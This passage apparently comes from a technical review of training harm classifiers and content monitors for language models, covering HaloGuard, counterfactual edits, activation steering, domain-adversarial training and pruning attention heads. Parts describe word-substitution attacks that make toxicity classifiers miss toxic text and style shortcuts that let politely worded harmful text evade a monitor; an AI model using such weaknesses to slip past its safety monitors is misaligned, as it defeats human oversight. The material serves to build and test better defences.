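Each harmful subcategory has at least one harmless counterpart, which covers the same topic from one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism or forensics. The developers also apply role-play frames, encodings and formatting to both the harmful and the harmless examples, so that features such as a block of code aren't a sign of harm. They keep each pair and all its translations together when they split the data for training and testing.

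The 0.8-billion-parameter version averages an F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks of harmful prompts, compared with 87.0 for the best competitor, the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard-Qwen. The smaller model misses 9.5% of harmful prompts and flags 4.3% of harmless ones. A 4-billion-parameter version averages an F1 of about 92.

This is a strong result for such a small guard, but the developers don't report results for a version trained without the style anchors or without the pairs. The better scores could come from the detailed policy, the number of examples, the underlying Qwen3.5 models or all of these.

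The anchors may also have helped by making the training data resemble the tests. Four of the seven benchmarks come from the same collections as some of the anchors, although the developers used only the training portions. The small HaloGuard leads PolyGuard-Qwen by an average of 4.5 points on those four and 3.2 points on the other three. The 3.2-point lead comes entirely from OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where HaloGuard scores 83.7 and PolyGuard-Qwen scores 74.1. They tie on the other two benchmarks. So familiarity with the sources can't explain the whole lead, but the evidence for this comes from only one benchmark.

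HaloGuard also shows that balancing a cue across harmful and harmless training prompts may not be enough to stop a classifier from relying on it. An early version was trained on translations of harmful prompts only, and it flagged the Chinese translation of "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated both harmful and harmless prompts into 46 other languages. In their multilingual evaluation, the small version flagged 22.5% of harmless Chinese, Japanese and Korean prompts, about the same as the 22.1% for English. But it flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages such as Hindi, and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages.

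The developers attribute the false alarms to limited coverage, noting that only 29% of the Indic training records are harmful, compared with 45% of the English ones. That explanation is odd, because a smaller share of harmful examples would normally make a classifier flag less. Whatever the cause, a developer who balances a cue still needs to measure errors separately for each value of that cue.

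HaloGuard classifies only prompts, so its anchors make synthetic text resemble what people type. A classifier that monitors a language model's responses would need anchors taken from that model's own output.

### Who should write the edits

People can write pairs like HaloGuard's by making small edits that change the label, but this is slow. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human edits with those of ChatGPT and two weaker models, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice. The researchers trained RoBERTa sexism and hate speech classifiers on equal amounts of data, with edits making up a quarter of the sexism data and half of the hate speech data. They tested the classifiers on several datasets from other sources.

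Human edits gave the best results on unfamiliar hate speech data, while a mixture of human and model edits was best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits were a close second to the human ones. RoBERTa trained on human edits did worse on its original dataset but better on nearly all the others, as one would expect if the edits had removed shortcuts that worked only on the original dataset.

Models often failed to change the label. Two of the researchers checked 100 edits per model for each task, and ChatGPT's edits had the wrong label 14% of the time for sexism and 42% for hate speech. Flan-T5 changed "more" to "less" in "Men are more willing to take risks than women", which is still a sexist generalisation. ChatGPT also changed much more of each text than people did. In the hate speech data, it altered about 14.5 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, compared with 6.7 for people. Larger edits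 are more likely to change the style along with the label.

The comparison somewhat favours people, because earlier projects had checked the human edits and removed invalid ones, while Sen and colleagues deliberately left the models' edits unchecked. ChatGPT did surprisingly well given that 42% of its hate speech labels were wrong. A current model might match human editors if people checked its edits, but this study can't show whether it would.

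Model-written edits can also let a classifier use authorship to predict the label. In the sexism data, human editors had only turned sexist texts into harmless ones, so Sen and colleagues had the models do the same. Every ChatGPT text in that training set was therefore labelled non-sexist. The resulting classifier might learn to associate ChatGPT's style with that label, and the tests on existing datasets weren't designed to reveal this. The hate speech data avoids the problem because it has edits in both directions. Developers who use a model to edit human texts can avoid it the same way, or by having the model rewrite some texts without changing their label.

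Pairs take less work to make from templates. Markov and colleagues filled sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object like a "black blanket", which made it harmless. After they added 69,000 curated synthetic examples, their classifier's area under the precision–recall curve for hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. The curve plots the share of flags that are correct against recall as the threshold changes. Quality mattered more than quantity. The classifier got worse when they added twice as much synthetic text as they had labelled data and took the labels from the prompts that produced the text.

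### Keeping synthetic data diverse

If synthetic harmful examples all resemble one another, a classifier can learn the resemblance instead of the harm. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, studied how diversity affects classifiers for toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and answers that contradict their source. Activation steering makes a model produce such text by changing its activations as it writes:

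h ← h + λv

Here h is the model's activations and λ is the steering strength. In the simplest version, v is the average difference between activations on examples with and without the unwanted behaviour.

The researchers replaced the examples of bad behaviour in each training set with steered text from OLMo-2-7B, trained a classifier, and tested it on the original test data. They compared this classifier with one trained on text that the same model produced when prompted to misbehave. The best steered data beat the prompted data for three of the four behaviours. But only 41 of the 136 steered runs beat the prompted data, and none of the 28 toxicity runs did.

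Stronger steering usually made the behaviour clearer and the texts less varied. In seven of eight combinations of model and behaviour, the set of responses became easier to compress, which is a sign of repetition. Steering success alone was a poor guide to which data would train a good classifier. A better one was the harmonic mean of success s, coherence c and diversity d:

3 / (1/s + 1/c + 1/d)

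This measure is low if any of the three is low, but its correlation with the classifier's AUC was at most 0.49 in the main experiment. It can help in choosing settings, but it can't replace testing the classifier.

The experiment also has an imbalance in who wrote the examples. Steered OLMo wrote all the bad examples and none of the good ones, so a classifier could learn to recognise steered OLMo text instead of bad content. Less varied text would make this easier, which might be one reason why diversity helped. Deshpande and colleagues tracked response length because a classifier could use it as a shortcut, but they didn't test whether a classifier could use authorship in the same way. A simple way to check would be to steer OLMo to write good examples as well.

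### Domain-adversarial training

A developer can also leave the texts unchanged and train the network to ignore their source. OpenAI used this method, domain-adversarial training, in its 2022 moderation system. Models trained on public datasets did badly on text from OpenAI's own products, which was usually longer and often contained worked examples for the language model. OpenAI had plenty of this text but few labels for it.

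The method has three parts. A feature extractor turns each text into a list of numbers, a classifier predicts harm from them, and a critic tries to tell public texts from product texts. The critic gives each text a score, and its objective is the difference between the average scores of the two groups:

D = | average critic score on public texts − average critic score on product texts |

Training solves

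min over extractor and classifier of { classification loss + λ · max over critic of D }

The critic maximizes D, while the extractor adjusts the features to minimize D and still help the classifier. Only the classification loss needs harm labels. Markov and colleagues set λ to 0.01 and used 100,000 unlabelled product texts.

The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve on product text. "Full data" adds 69,000 synthetic texts and 60,000 labelled product texts to the public data.

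| Category | Public data | Public data, adversarial | Full data | Full data, adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.443 | 0.533 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.943 | 0.939 |

Adversarial training helped in all eight categories when only public data was used, but with the full data it helped in five and slightly hurt in three. Labelled product text usually helped far more than adversarial training did. Markov and colleagues suspect that the network couldn't find features that worked very well for both kinds of text.

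To make a classifier ignore authorship, a developer could replace the two groups with text by people and text by a model. But this can destroy information about harm when one author writes more of it. In the invented training set, 75% of people's texts and 12.5% of the model's are harmful. If the features looked exactly the same for both authors, the classifier would have to flag the same share q of each author's texts. Its error rate would be at least

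0.6 · |0.75 − q| + 0.4 · |0.125 − q|

which is smallest at q = 0.75, where it equals 25%. A classifier that ignored authorship completely in this way could therefore never be more than 75% accurate on that data, even if harm were obvious in every text. Reweighting first removes the problem, because both authors then have the same rate of harm. OpenAI's small λ also made the pressure mild.

Later results give little reason to prefer this method. Fomin penalized activations that reveal which dataset a text came from, but this barely improved accuracy on unseen data. HaloGuard's developers focused on the training texts instead.

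Labelling text from the system being monitored is probably the safer choice for a developer who can afford it. Markov and colleagues made this cheaper by choosing some texts at random, some because the current classifier gave them a high score, and some because it gave them a score close to 0.5. About 40% of the chosen texts contained something undesired, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

Choosing texts this way can miss errors caused by a style shortcut. If the classifier confidently scores a politely written harmful text as harmless, only the random part of the sample can include it. A developer who suspects a style shortcut should make the random part larger, or have a second classifier trained on different data choose some of the texts.

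### Switching off attention heads

A developer can also change a trained classifier without retraining it. Furniturewala and Zubiaga trained BERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw's human-written comments and, separately, on ToxiGen's GPT-3-written statements. They switched off each of the 144 attention heads in turn and measured the effect.

The Jigsaw classifiers each depended heavily on one attention head. Switching it off cut BERT's accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and RoBERTa's by 11.6, on a test set that was half toxic. For the ToxiGen classifiers, switching off any single head cut accuracy by no more than about half a point.

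The researchers next attacked the classifiers by replacing words in a text until the prediction changed. For example, replacing "observations" with "terms" in a comment about "imbeciles" made a classifier label it harmless. The researchers then looked for heads that contributed to these errors and switched off the two that contributed most. The table compares switching off these heads with retraining on a mixture of normal and attacked texts.

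| Classifier | Normal texts, heads off | Attacked texts, heads off | Normal texts, retrained | Attacked texts, retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.7% | 66.0% | 88.7% | 65.8% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 93.9% | 73.1% | 83.6% | 59.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 81.4% | 29.1% | 82.9% | 45.3% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 85.5% | 29.8% | 86.5% | 58.9% |

Accuracy on the attacked texts was close to zero before either repair. Switching off two heads lowered accuracy on normal texts by less than 1 point in every case, and on Jigsaw this repair worked at least as well as the other one, retraining.

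The Jigsaw result is much less useful than it looks, because only 7.9% of the texts in that test set were toxic. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also varied the toxic share, and this makes it possible to separate the effects on toxic and harmless texts. If switching off the heads raises accuracy by T points on attacked toxic texts and by H points on attacked harmless ones, the overall gain at a toxic share t is

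gain = t · T + (1 − t) · H

For RoBERTa, the gain was 87.1 points when 10% of the texts were toxic and 9.9 points when 90% were. Together, these figures imply a gain of about 97 points on non-toxic texts and about 0 on toxic ones. For BERT, the corresponding gains are about 74 and 0. So the repair corrected false alarms but recovered almost none of the toxic texts that the attack had hidden.

The same calculation on normal texts implies that recall fell by about 21 points for BERT and 41 for RoBERTa. The heads were detecting toxicity, as the researchers conclude, and without them the classifiers called nearly everything harmless. On ToxiGen, the repair looked weaker but recovered about 14% of the attacked toxic texts for BERT and 40% for RoBERTa. Anyone who tries this on a monitor should measure recall separately. Masking the refusal shortcut, as in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, was safer in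 this respect because the method penalised new mistakes on ordinary responses.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga motivate their work with the claim that classifiers trained on human text often misclassify toxic text from language models. They don't test this claim, since they never run a Jigsaw classifier on ToxiGen or the reverse. The contrast between one dominant head and many minor ones doesn't show an effect of authorship either, because Jigsaw's comments are often openly rude, while ToxiGen's statements express prejudice about minorities more subtly. A single head may be enough to detect insults, whoever wrote them.
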